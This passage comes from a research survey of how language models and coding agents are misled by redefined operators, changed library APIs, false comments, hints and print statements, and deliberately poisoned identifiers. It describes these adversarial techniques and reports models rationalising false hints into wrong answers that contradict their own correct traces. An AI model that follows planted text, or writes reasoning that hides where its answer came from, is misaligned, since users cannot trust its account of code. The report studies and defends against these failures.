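Every model in the table did worse with swapped operators than with new symbols, with one small exception from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model has to learn new rules in both cases, so the old meanings probably cause the extra drop in performance. Face/Off found the same pattern for identifiers, where misleading names reduced performance more than anonymous ones.

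Asking models to reason step by step didn't help them apply the swapped meanings. It raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 29% to 75% under the standard K rules, but the score went from 4% to 3% under the swapped rules. The notation of the rules could make a large difference. QwQ 32B solved 71% of the swapped problems when the rules were written in K and 7% when the same swapped meanings were written as small-step rules.

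Thimmaiah and colleagues tested whether the models could read the formal notation by asking them to match single rules with English descriptions, choosing from five options. Most models were nearly perfect, even with the swapped rules, so they could recognise what a rule meant and still fail to apply it throughout a program. The all-or-nothing scoring makes this failure look worse than it is, though, because a model that misreads one operator in twenty will get many whole programs wrong.

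The table covers only short programs, with a median of 19 lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the swapped operators well in these programs but less well in longer ones. On programs that a language model had translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines, swapping the operators lowered its score under the K rules from 94% to 85%. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, Gemini's score fell from 69% to 26%, and GPT-5 mini's fell from 51% to 14%. Using new symbols instead did less harm here too, leaving Gemini at 49% and GPT-5 mini at 23%.

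The other two tasks cover the steps within a run. In one, the model lists the rules that apply in programs whose variables don't change until the last step. Swapping the operators lowered o3-mini's score from 93% to 65% with K rules, but Gemini's only from 99% to 98%. In the other, the model writes out the entire run, with every rule and every intermediate value. Only four models ever succeeded, and the best, Gemini, scored 35%. Gemini did no worse with swapped operators than with standard ones, so its main obstacle was the length of the answer.

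### A simpler question about the same programs

The tasks may simply have been too long. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up, requires much less of a model. The model has to predict whether a C\* program will run successfully or stop with an error and, if it stops, identify the rule that the program breaks. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were division by zero, remainder by zero, an undeclared variable, `break` outside a loop, and `continue` outside a loop.

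Among the best open models, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 99% on the short human-written programs with standard K rules, 77% with swapped operators and 98% with new symbols. Ministral 3 14B, reasoning step by step, scored 99%, 79% and 91%. But Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, also reasoning step by step, scored lower with new symbols (72%) than with swapped operators (81%), as did most of the weaker models. Across all models and both notations, the median fall was 19 points for swapped operators and 32 for new symbols, the reverse of what PLSemanticsBench had found.

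The choice of faults probably explains much of this. Swapping leaves the remainder operator, variable declarations, `break` and `continue` unchanged, so only division by zero directly involves a symbol with a new meaning. Division is now written with an asterisk, so `5 * 0` is an error and `5 / 0` is a harmless multiplication. Division by zero is the fault in one sixth of the programs, so a model that missed all of these and no others would lose about 17 points, close to what the best models lost. New symbols also replace `break` and `continue`, and Marinov and colleagues found that accuracy fell most on those two faults.

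The follow-up therefore doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it shows that unfamiliar symbols are themselves hard for models, particularly small ones, and that models can get even a yes-or-no judgement about a program wrong when a familiar operator changes its meaning. The problem was worse on long programs. On the machine-generated ones, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 89% under standard K rules and 58% with swapped operators. The researchers tested only open models, so the study provides no evidence about the strongest commercial ones.

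### Redefinitions outside programming

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) tested three somewhat newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on 30 short digital-logic problems. Some of the problems redefined a standard operator or component.

In Boolean algebra, which calculates with true and false, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". In one problem, models had to simplify AB + A′B with AB redefined to mean A + B. The answer is B under the usual definition, but under the new one the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true because either A or A′ must be true. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered B, while Claude used the new definition.

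On a different problem, Claude made the opposite choice. The prompt described a "NAND gate" that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves. Claude rejected the description and used standard NAND behaviour instead. Thota and colleagues marked this as an error, but that is debatable. An engineer who read the description in a specification might well suspect a mistake, though the best response would be to ask.

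Claude and ChatGPT each got 86% of the redefinition problems right, and Gemini got 71%. These percentages fit a set of seven problems, with one mistake each for Claude and ChatGPT and two for Gemini. The mistakes show that these models sometimes ignored a definition in a one-line problem, but seven problems would be far too few to rank the models or estimate how often they do this.

The tendency isn't specific to symbols, and making models larger doesn't reliably fix it. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) gave new values to well-known physical constants and units of measure. Larger models did worse than smaller ones and were more often confident in a wrong answer. Changing the prompt made some difference but didn't stop models from falling back on memorised values.

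Training might help. *Code over Words* (2026) trains a model on pairs of game positions that look identical but have contradictory rules, so the model can't get the answer from the board's appearance. The model writes the current rules as a Python program instead of choosing moves itself, and an ordinary search program uses that code to plan. When the rules change, the model rewrites the program.

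### When a library changes after training

Library maintainers often change familiar functions for ordinary reasons. A new version may rename a function's parameter, change the type of its result, or remove the function. A model's knowledge of the library stops at the end of its training data, so a developer who wants code for the new version will often paste the current documentation into the prompt. The model then has two descriptions of the same function, one from its training data and one from the prompt.

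*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict using 270 real changes to eight Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas and SciPy. All the changes were released after December 2023. In 45 cases, the library removed a function or marked it for removal, and recommended an alternative. Another 128 changes modified an existing function, and 97 added a new one. The study tested 11 models whose knowledge ended before these releases: versions of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen, and GPT-4o mini.

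Each model had to write a short, complete example that used the changed function. The prompt contained either a brief description of the change or that description plus the official documentation. Ashik and colleagues measured the adoption rate, which is the share of examples that made at least some use of the change. GPT-5 mini judged adoption, and it agreed with human judges 91.4% of the time on a sample of 1,000. They also measured the executable rate, which is the share of adopting examples that ran without an error in the version of the library that introduced the change.

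| What the prompt contained | Adopted the change | Of those, ran without error |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 75% | 43% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning and self-reflection | 95% | 74% |

Documentation helped most, raising the share of attempts that both used the change and ran from roughly a third to about three fifths. GPT-4o mini did best overall. With documentation, it adopted 99% of the changes, and 77% of those examples ran.

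Self-reflection is a second pass over the finished code. The prompt tells the model to check that the old function is gone, that the new one has all its required parameters, that no arguments are invented, and that the code is valid Python. If any check fails, the model is told to rewrite the example. Reasoning before writing raised the share of examples that ran by less than two percentage points, and self-reflection added about six more. Some of that gain may come from fixing ordinary mistakes rather than remembered APIs, because the prompt also checks for valid Python. After self-reflection, 48% of the examples that failed to run failed for reasons unrelated to the API change.

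In the failures that did concern the change, models often seem to have relied on what they remembered instead of the documentation they were given. Of the 195 examples that still ignored a change after self-reflection, 42% left it out entirely and 16% used only the old function. In one case, the documentation described `numpy.unique_values`, a function new in NumPy 2.0. GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`. The old function still exists, so the code was usable, but it wasn't what the prompt had asked for.

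Ashik and colleagues found that models struggled most with modified functions, and suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts most strongly with what a model has memorized. The adoption rates support this, since models given documentation adopted 87% of modifications, compared with 97% of new functions and 95% of replacements for old ones. The executable rates are weaker evidence than they seem, because CodeLlama-13B accounts for nearly all of the difference between the averages of 58% for modified functions and 64% for new ones. Only 14% of that model's examples for modified functions ran, and without it both averages are about 63%.

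The models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones have learned newer libraries. *The Real Python AI Benchmark* (2026), from the tutorial site Real Python, scores new models on recent Python features. Claude Fable 5.2 got 13 of 14 modern idioms and Gemini 4 Carbon got 12 of 15. However, the benchmark tests what a model learned in training, so it is weak evidence of what the model does when the prompt contradicts that training. Libraries will also keep changing after any model's training ends.

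### Is a swapped built-in too artificial to matter?

No sensible programmer swaps two built-in functions by writing `len, print = print, len`. One could argue that it was reasonable for the models in the 2023 experiment to keep using the functions' usual meanings, since a line like that is more likely to be a joke or a mistake than a real instruction. A code model that questioned every call to `len` would also be less useful. On this view, the experiment measures a weakness that never shows up in real code.

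Operators change meaning quite often in real code. Python, C++, Scala and many other languages let a programmer decide what `+` does for a new type of object, which is called operator overloading. Python's `pathlib` module, for example, uses the division sign to join parts of a file path. Thimmaiah and colleagues describe a Python class in which `+` subtracts, so that adding objects holding 10 and 3 gives 7. Well-known overloads are a weak test of whether models notice a new meaning, because models have already learned them from training data, which doesn't include overloads private to one company's code.

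The API study addresses the objection more directly, because none of its 270 changes was invented to trick a model. Even with a clear description, official documentation and a prompt asking for the changed function, models sometimes wrote the old call. Remembered usage therefore affects models outside puzzles too, though much less than in the swap experiments. With documentation, models adopted the change 93% of the time, while the 2023 completion models in the swap experiments never preferred the right answer. These figures can't be compared closely, because the API study used an easier task and mostly later models, but they suggest that models fail completely only in extreme cases.

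The API study counts an example as a success if it runs, even if the result is wrong, so it misses silent errors, which are the most worrying kind for security. A wrong parameter usually produces an error message that a developer will see. An attacker would prefer a change that produces none. For example, after `min, max = max, min`, code that calls `min` on a list of numbers runs normally but returns the largest. PLSemanticsBench measures such errors, but in an invented language.

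All these experiments also put the new definition in the prompt. Their scores therefore overstate how well a model would do if an attacker hid the definition in another file and the model could neither search for it nor run the code.

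## Do reasoning and warnings help when comments or names contradict the code?

Working through a program line by line in writing protects language models from many false comments. A model can do this if the prompt tells it to, and reasoning models do it by default before they answer. However, a model sometimes traces a program correctly and still gives the false answer. Warnings have helped less than reasoning, and in the one detailed study of a 2026 model they made no difference.

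### False comments, messages and hints

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment. It tested 17 models on 1,279 questions, each asking what a short Python program would return for a given input. A language model wrote 800 of the programs, in which the function is called `f`. The other 479 questions came from 85 solutions, with meaningful names, that people had submitted to LeetCode, a site for programming exercises.

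Lam and colleagues removed the original comments and then added one of three kinds of false text. False comments are general statements that contradict the code, for example that a variable is never used. False print statements contain the same kind of message, which the program displays as it runs without changing what it returns. False hints are comments that give a specific wrong return value. GPT-4o wrote the false text, and the researchers checked that it was wrong. The function from the beginning of this report might look like this with a false comment and a false hint:

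```python
def find_largest(numbers):
    largest = numbers[0]  # this variable has no effect on the result
    for number in numbers:
        if number > largest: largest = number
    return largest  # the return value is 5
```

Given the list `[3, 8, 5]`, it still returns 8.

Each model answered the questions twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on clean code and the drop, in percentage points, caused by each kind of false text. In each cell, the first number is for direct answers and the second is for step-by-step reasoning.

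| Model | Clean code | Loss from false comments | Loss from false prints | Loss from false hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69 / 92 | 13 / 5 | 14 / 5 | 9 / 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72 / 86 | 6 / 5 | 7 / 5 | 18 / 7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 / 89 | 24 / 6 | 26 / 13 | 8 / 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52 / 75 | 11 / 16 | 17 / 32 | 6 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68 / 90 | 18 / 16 | 13 / 17 | 12 / 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59 / 78 | 5 / 8 | 8 / 12 | 8 / 6 |
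| Qwen2.5 72B | 58 / 83 | 9 / 6 | 14 / 13 | 14 / 5 |
| Average of all 17 | 57 / 78 | 13 / 11 | 13 / 15 | 11 / 5 |

Reasoning helped most against false hints. A model that must answer without reasoning first can copy the value in the hint instead of working through the code, and models were most likely to do this on the harder LeetCode programs. On those programs, false hints lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 32 points when it answered directly, while false comments and print statements lowered it by only 7 or 8.

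Reasoning helped much less against false print statements, which on average lowered accuracy by slightly more points with reasoning than without. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the loss nearly doubled. A model that simulates a program has to deal with every line that runs, including the print statements, and Lam and colleagues found that models often copied the messages into their reasoning and then relied on them. Even so, nearly every model gave more correct answers with reasoning, because reasoning raised accuracy so much in general.

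The published paper reports that models lost an average of 23.2% of their original accuracy when answering directly and 13.8% when reasoning step by step. The preprint's averages are almost identical, and half the weight in them goes to a test that disorganises the code itself, with neutral names, convoluted conditions and useless extra lines. The separate figures for each type of false text are therefore a better guide to its effect. With reasoning, the relative loss fell from 24% to 15% for comments, from 24% to 20% for print statements, and from 20% to 6% for hints.

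### How a correct trace can end in a wrong answer

In one question, a function finds the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers alternately rise and fall by one. For the list `[2, 3, 4, 3, 4]` the answer is 4, but a false hint gave it as 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went through the loops correctly and wrote that the variable holding the answer had reached 4. Two lines later, it gave the final value as 3. Without the hint, it did the same calculation and answered 4.

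Other models invented a reason for the false answer. Qwen2.5 72B had to predict the output of a function that counts the characters in a string. One of the false messages was that the return statement ignores all variables and gives an empty list. The model worked out all the counts, then wrote that the function returns an empty list because its return statement "is independent of any variables".

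In their conference slides, Lam and colleagues call this rationalisation and distinguish it from distraction, in which false text merely draws the model away from the code. A model that rationalises gets one result from its own trace and a conflicting one from the text, then writes an argument to justify the text's result. The argument may look like careful analysis to a user who doesn't check it against the code.

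A model's written reasoning may not show where a mistake came from. In one case, GPT-4o correctly worked out the contents of a dictionary, then concluded that the step that fills it has no effect. That conclusion matched a false comment in the code, which GPT-4o never mentioned in its reasoning.

A model can also get the right answer for a bad reason, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it has read the code correctly. In a separate test, Lam and colleagues gave models an output and asked for any input that would produce it. False comments raised the average score for direct answers by 2 points. In one case, GPT-4o inferred from the comments that most of the operations didn't matter, looked for an input that would avoid them, and found a valid one. Without the comments, it tried to work through the operations and made a mistake. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports that Orvalho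 and Kwiatkowska (2025) also observed correct predictions with flawed explanations.

Reasoning is least useful when the relevant code is missing. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) describes an agent that had to decide whether two snippets were equivalent. One snippet called `has_value` and the other called `IsEmpty`, but the agent was not shown the code of either function. It assumed from the names that the two functions always give opposite answers, and concluded that the snippets were equivalent. Each step of its argument followed from the one before, but the argument depended on that assumption.

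### Reasoning models

Lam and colleagues also tested three models that OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had trained to reason at length before answering. They ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low and high reasoning effort. The table shows the models' results on the LeetCode questions, with one attempt per question.

| Model | Clean code | Loss from false comments | Loss from false prints | Loss from false hints |
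|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, low effort | 99.0% | 12.3 | 3.6 | 19.6 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100.0% | 5.6 | 0.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8% | 2.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| QwQ 32B | 99.0% | 4.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ almost always rejected the false hints, which shows that training can produce a model that relies on its own trace of the code over the text. But their average reasoning length more than doubled, from 906 to 2,597 tokens (word fragments) for DeepSeek-R1 and from 1,518 to 3,713 for QwQ.

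For o3-mini, more reasoning reduced the damage from false comments but increased the damage from false hints. Some of its high-effort answers reached the 20,000-token limit and may have been cut off. But its answers averaged only 3,767 tokens, so cut-off answers probably explain no more than half of the 28-point loss. The rest probably occurred because longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to reconsider a correct answer and reject it.

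QwQ's worst failures were of this kind. One function should have returned -1, but its hint gave the value as 12. QwQ calculated -1 twice before it mentioned the hint. It then repeated the calculation several times, still got -1, and started looking for combinations of numbers that would produce 12. The input happened to contain 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 12, and QwQ used this to justify the hint. It then wrote "Hmm" thousands of times until it reached its token limit. Lam and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". It was rare, occurring on 4 of the 479 questions, and it matters more for the cost of running QwQ than for its accuracy.

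### Telling a model to ignore the comments

On the LeetCode questions, Lam and colleagues told three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered directly. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-V3 with false comments, from 40% to 42%; it scored 68% on clean code.

The instruction helped more when models also reasoned step by step. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy with false comments rose from 70% to 82%, about halfway back to its 92% on clean code. GPT-4o improved from 87% to 89% and Qwen2.5 72B from 85% to 86%, which left both about 5 points below their scores on clean code. Reasoning may give a model the opportunity to act on the warning, since it can leave the comments out of the steps it writes.

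Face/Off's warnings about altered names also failed to close the gap. Self-reflection with a specific checklist worked better for changed APIs, raising the share of examples that ran. A model can more easily check whether an old function is still in its code than follow a general instruction to ignore part of what it has read.

### A newer model and obfuscated JavaScript

CodeCrash tested models from 2024 and early 2025. The best evidence on a newer model is *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Luis Guzmán Lorenzo's case study of Claude Opus 4.6, conducted in March and April 2026.

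Websites send their JavaScript to every visitor's browser, where anyone can copy it. Some owners therefore obfuscate the code, rewriting it so that it still works but is hard to read. The obfuscator in this study scrambled the order of the steps and moved many of the names into an encoded table. Deobfuscation is the attempt to make the code readable again. An owner who wants to hinder copying can put false names into the program before obfuscating it, so that anyone who decodes the table recovers those names. Guzmán Lorenzo, who does this on his own website, presents it as a way to make copying take more work.

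He began with exploratory tests on readable code. One program simulated a network of points that repel one another. Opus 4.6 corrected all nine false names in two tests by following the plus and minus signs in the formulas and checking what data the objects contained. In seven further tests, it dismissed false comments and other planted text, such as legal threats, as irrelevant or as attempts to manipulate it. Opus 4.6 did much better than the CodeCrash models, but each of these few tests was run only once, and the model also had tools for running code.

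After obfuscation, the model stopped correcting the names. The repulsion strength was falsely named `attraction`, and the damping, which slows the points down, was named `amplification`. When the prompt only asked for deobfuscation, the model kept false names in all eight runs on this program and in all five runs on a second program, which finds the shortest path across a grid. The model had no tools in these runs, but an earlier run with tools had the same outcome.

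The model often seemed to interpret the code correctly. In 15 of 17 runs, its answer contained both a false name and a correct description of the operation, such as a comment about the strength of the repulsion next to a variable called `attraction`. Guzmán Lorenzo counted these cases himself, knowing which names were false.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) also reports that a model's answer can contradict its reasoning. Models had to judge definitions of software terms, some of which the researchers had falsified by removing an essential element. In one case, Opus 4.6 supplied the missing element in its reasoning and still accepted the incomplete definition. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one model without reasoning had rejected. These 78 cases don't show that reasoning makes models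 worse at the task, because several models without reasoning had a chance to catch each error.

#### Warning the model and changing the task

Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts on the simulation, with three runs each. One simply asked the model to deobfuscate the code. Two asked it to verify the names, in one case by checking that each name matched the mathematics. The last warned that the table might contain adversarial names and told the model to check each one against the structure of the algorithm. Both false names appeared in the code in all 12 runs. The model spent longer on the prompts that asked for verification, about 53 seconds compared with 37, so those requests apparently had some effect.

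Changing the task worked much better. The table shows how many of five runs had each name in the code.

| Request | `attraction` (false) | `repulsion` (correct) | `amplification` (false) | `damping` (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Asking for a fresh implementation removed the false names in all five runs on the pathfinding program. Overall, it cut the survival rate of false names from 100% to between 0 and 20%. The new versions kept the formulas and numerical settings that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, but he didn't establish that they behaved identically to the originals in every respect. A fresh implementation is therefore a poor substitute if the user needs to know exactly what the original does.

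Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that a request to deobfuscate makes the model work like a translator, who keeps the words of the source and adds notes. He also suggests that keeping a false name beside a correct description may be good restoration rather than a mistake. The decoded names are the best available record of what the programmer wrote, and someone who asks for the original code may want them even if they are wrong.

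The warnings don't settle this question, because checking a name is a different task from replacing it, and none of the four prompts plainly told the model to rename a variable whose name was wrong. When the model was explicitly asked to rewrite the code with correct names, those names appeared in every run. The false names often remained as well, which is harder to explain as faithful restoration. But the scoring may exaggerate how often this happened, because the scoring program looked for a false name anywhere in a block of code, including in any comments. It could therefore count a run as a failure if the model renamed a variable and noted the old name in a comment beside it.

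False names didn't need to be plausible for the model to keep them. In all five runs, it kept `combustion` as a name for repulsion and `invoice` for the function that estimates distance in the pathfinding program. But when all the names in the simulation came from engineering, the model replaced them in every run. It may have done so because the vocabulary as a whole belonged to a different subject, although names from finance and game development gave mixed results.

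Asking a second model to check the result wasn't reliable either. Guzmán Lorenzo gave deobfuscated code, with false names and correct comments, to a fresh copy of Opus 4.6 and to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Each noticed the problem in two of three runs, and neither ever corrected all the names. This code was readable, so the result also casts some doubt on the perfect score in the exploratory tests.

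The study is best read as evidence that this failure can happen. One person designed the tests, ran them and judged the results, using two programs and mostly one model, with three to six runs per condition in the main experiments. The differences between 12 out of 12 and 0 or 1 out of 5 are large enough to take seriously, but they are little evidence of how often other models would keep false names in other code.

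### Removing comments and names

A tool can easily strip all comments from code before a model reads it, so the model doesn't have to be asked to disregard misleading ones. But this also removes useful information, because most comments are accurate. In *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-Coder trained on commented code produced exactly the expected repair for 12.8% of bugs when the code had comments, and for 5.1% when it had none.

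Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, gave weaker models comments that stronger models had written while solving programming problems. Comments from correct solutions raised Pass@1 by 17.2% on average, while comments written for a different problem lowered it by 20.8%. Removing every comment would therefore give up a benefit almost as large as the harm it prevents. Ordinary comments probably help less than these did, because they rarely describe a whole solution. Removing comments also leaves false names and print statements in place.

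Neutral renaming removes misleading names, but it can also hurt performance when the names are honest. The clearest evidence is in CodeCrash, where Lam and colleagues replaced honest names with placeholders. Models that answered directly lost 8 points on average on the LeetCode programs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 17. The average loss was only 2 points on the synthetic programs, whose original names were less informative. False comments lowered scores on the LeetCode programs by 16 points on average, about twice as much as removing honest names.

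Renaming reduces models' accuracy most when the task is to say what the code is for. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested models that suggest a name for a function. Replacing names in the code with placeholders lowered the models' F1 score by 13% for Java and 30% for Python. F1 combines the share of suggested words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model suggests.

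### Training models to rely less on names

Training on renamed code makes models more robust, but in Face/Off it somewhat reduced accuracy on ordinary code and didn't solve the problem. Gao and colleagues tried to keep the useful part of the names and remove only the misleading part. In one of their examples, a model named a sorting function correctly until they renamed its variable `arr` to `f`. The model then suggested `open`, probably because programmers often use `f` for a file in functions that open files.

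Their method, CREAM, trains a model to make three predictions about each program: one from the code without its names, one from the names alone, and one from both together. If the scores for these predictions are *Z*<sub>code</sub>, *Z*<sub>names</sub> and *Z*<sub>both</sub>, the final score is

*Z*<sub>code</sub> + *Z*<sub>both</sub> + (1 − *α*) *Z*<sub>names</sub>.

The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the names-only prediction to remove. Names still count in the combined prediction, where the model can weigh them against the rest of the code. In the example, the names-only prediction favours `open`, so reducing its weight makes the model more likely to choose `sort`.

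Gao and colleagues tested CREAM on ordinary code and on code in which they had replaced each name with a random one from elsewhere in the data. The table shows the results for CodeBERT.

| Task | Ordinary code | Ordinary code, with CREAM | Replaced names | Replaced names, with CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a function's name (F1) | 40.8 | 40.5 | 17.9 | 26.1 |
| Detecting defects (accuracy) | 63.5% | 64.1% | 57.2% | 62.0% |
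| Classifying programs (accuracy) | 98.0% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 97.6% |

CREAM recovered most of the lost accuracy in detecting defects but only about a third of the loss in suggesting names. It barely reduced performance on ordinary code overall, though scores for suggesting names fell by about 2 points in JavaScript and Ruby. Raising *α* kept improving the results on replaced names, but beyond about 0.6 it began to hurt performance on ordinary code. The overall reduction was small partly because Gao and colleagues chose values that avoided much of that harm. The method has to be built into training, and they tested it only on small, specialised models.

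Another approach is to give the model the program's structure, such as its data flow, which records where each value comes from and where the program uses it. Gao and colleagues tested Devign, which detects defects using a graph of the program. Replacing the names lowered its accuracy by 4 points, compared with 6 for CodeBERT, which reads code as text. But Devign scored only 56% on ordinary code, 8 points below CodeBERT, and was still behind after the names changed. Its accuracy also had little room to fall because the task has only two possible answers.

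When the names changed, models that use program structure had larger drops in their program-classification scores than CodeBERT. TBCNN, which reads a program as a tree of its grammatical parts, fell from 97% to 68%, and ASTNN, another tree-based model, fell from 98% to 89%, while CodeBERT lost only 2 points. The trees still contained the names, so the tree-based models could learn to depend on those names. In Face/Off, Shen and colleagues also tested GraphCodeBERT, a version of CodeBERT with added data-flow information, and they describe excessive reliance on names as pervasive across the models they tested.

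## Are coding agents that can search and run a repository misled less?

In experiments so far, coding agents that can search and run a repository have been misled somewhat less. When researchers renamed nearly everything in a project, the agents still repaired most of the bugs they had repaired before, though some needed twice as many steps. Most of these experiments used names that were unfamiliar rather than deceptive. In a later test with deceptive names, agents running small or openly available models often wrote insecure code that they had not written under the original names.

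### How an agent repairs a bug

Many studies of coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from public Python projects. Each task gives the agent a real bug report and all the project's files as they were before the fix. A repair succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

Suppose an agent is given a bug report that `find_largest` crashes on an empty list. It will typically search the repository for that name and get the matching lines with their file paths. It then opens the file that looks most relevant, reads the code around the match, edits it, and runs some tests or a short script of its own. If a test fails, it reads the error message and tries again.

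The agent depends on names at almost every step. It takes its search terms from the report, so the search works only if the programmers used the same words in the code. It chooses which file to open from the names of files and folders. When the code it reads calls functions defined in other files, it has to infer what they do from their names unless it opens those files too. Agents often open very few files. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *RepoMirage* that GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at no more than three in 88.0%.

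An agent that runs the code can discover that it has misread something, because misleading names don't affect whether a test passes. But it must run the relevant code and interpret the result correctly.

Agents could also look up a function in the project's documentation, but they seldom seem to open the API reference. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 557 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. API reference files accounted for 40 of the agents' 3,033 interactions with documentation, or 1.3%. Agents may still get information from a library's makers in other ways, because Gao and Chen counted only documentation files in the repository. They could not detect agents reading docstrings or websites in a browser, or models using what they remembered from training.

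### Renaming a whole repository

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) presents SchrodingerRepo, the most thorough test of renaming. It places a translator between the agent and the repository. The translator splits the project's own names into words and replaces each word consistently. For example, `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` can also become `Ledger` in other names. File paths and module names change too, but Python's built-in functions and outside libraries keep their names.

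The translator also changes the names in the bug report and in the output of commands, so the agent sees one consistent vocabulary. If the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator changes it back to `QuerySet` before the command runs. The files on disk never change, so the renaming does not break code that looks up names while it runs. A mistake by the translator could still confuse an agent. Human reviewers checked 100 random examples of each kind of change and found that the task remained the same.

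Renaming is the second of SchrodingerRepo's four levels. The first rewords the bug report, the third reorders functions and classes within a file, and the fourth rewrites the code around the bug without changing its behaviour. Levels three and four do alter the files, but only those that the official fix changes. Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that nothing else had broken.

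They tested four models using mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work by typing commands. Each task had three altered versions, and the table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three.

| Model | Original | Report reworded | Names changed | Code reordered | Code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
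| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 42.3 |

All four changes together lowered the models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. In the three models that Chen and colleagues tested level by level, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single change. Renaming accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop and most of GPT-5.1's. Gemini's larger drop is not directly comparable, because they tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks that models seemed most likely to have memorised.

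The agents also did much more work. The next table gives the average number of actions and input tokens (the amount of text the model had to process) per task.

| Model | Actions: original | Actions: names changed | Actions: all four | Tokens: original | Tokens: names changed | Tokens: all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 178,000 | 468,000 | 466,000 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 14.9 | 19.8 | 66,000 | 137,000 | 234,000 |
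| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.2 | 98.1 | 99.8 | 1,047,000 | 3,332,000 | 3,702,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 51.0 | not tested | 92.4 | 1,142,000 | not tested | 2,695,000 |

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek used more than 80% of the extra actions to explore the repository by listing folders, searching, reading and running small experiments. They used comparatively few to edit or test a repair.

In one task from Django, a popular framework for building websites, the agent had to fix a bug in how Django automatically creates methods with names like `get_FOO_display()`. Django overwrote a programmer's own method if it had the same name. When the code kept its original names, the agent searched Django's `models` folder for the pattern, found two files and saw that Django installed its method without checking whether one already existed. It solved the task in 37 actions.

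With the new names, the agent listed the project's files and searched the source code and tests until it found the equivalent code, where the pattern was now `render_%s_label`. It then read the surrounding code, the tests and the configuration files, and set up a small reproduction of the bug to make sure. It took 217 actions to reach the same patch. The agents were limited to 250 actions per task, so an agent that has to explore this much on a harder bug may run out before it finishes.

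Renaming also affected a task that required no repair. Chen and colleagues asked two of the models 144 questions about three other repositories. With all four changes, GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7, and renaming alone caused most of that loss. DeepSeek's score fell only from 73.0 to 72.4, but the model took 43% more actions.

These results don't separate the effect of losing a helpful name from the effect of following a false one. `LedgerSuite` sounds like accounting software, so it is mildly misleading as well as unfamiliar. Face/Off could separate the two effects for single functions because it included neutral placeholders, but SchrodingerRepo has no version with them.

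### Memorised repositories or reliance on names

The agents may also have done worse because renaming made what they had memorized less useful. SWE-bench Verified uses well-known public projects whose bug reports and fixes have been online for years. A model that has memorized which Django file contains a bug can open that file without searching for it, but this helps less when the file has a different name.

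Chen and colleagues found strong signs of such memories before the main experiment. They gave models a task's identification number and small pieces of the bug report, without access to the repository, and human experts checked whether the answers contained details that were not in the prompt. Each model showed clear evidence of having seen more than 65% of the tasks and could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests for more than 18%.

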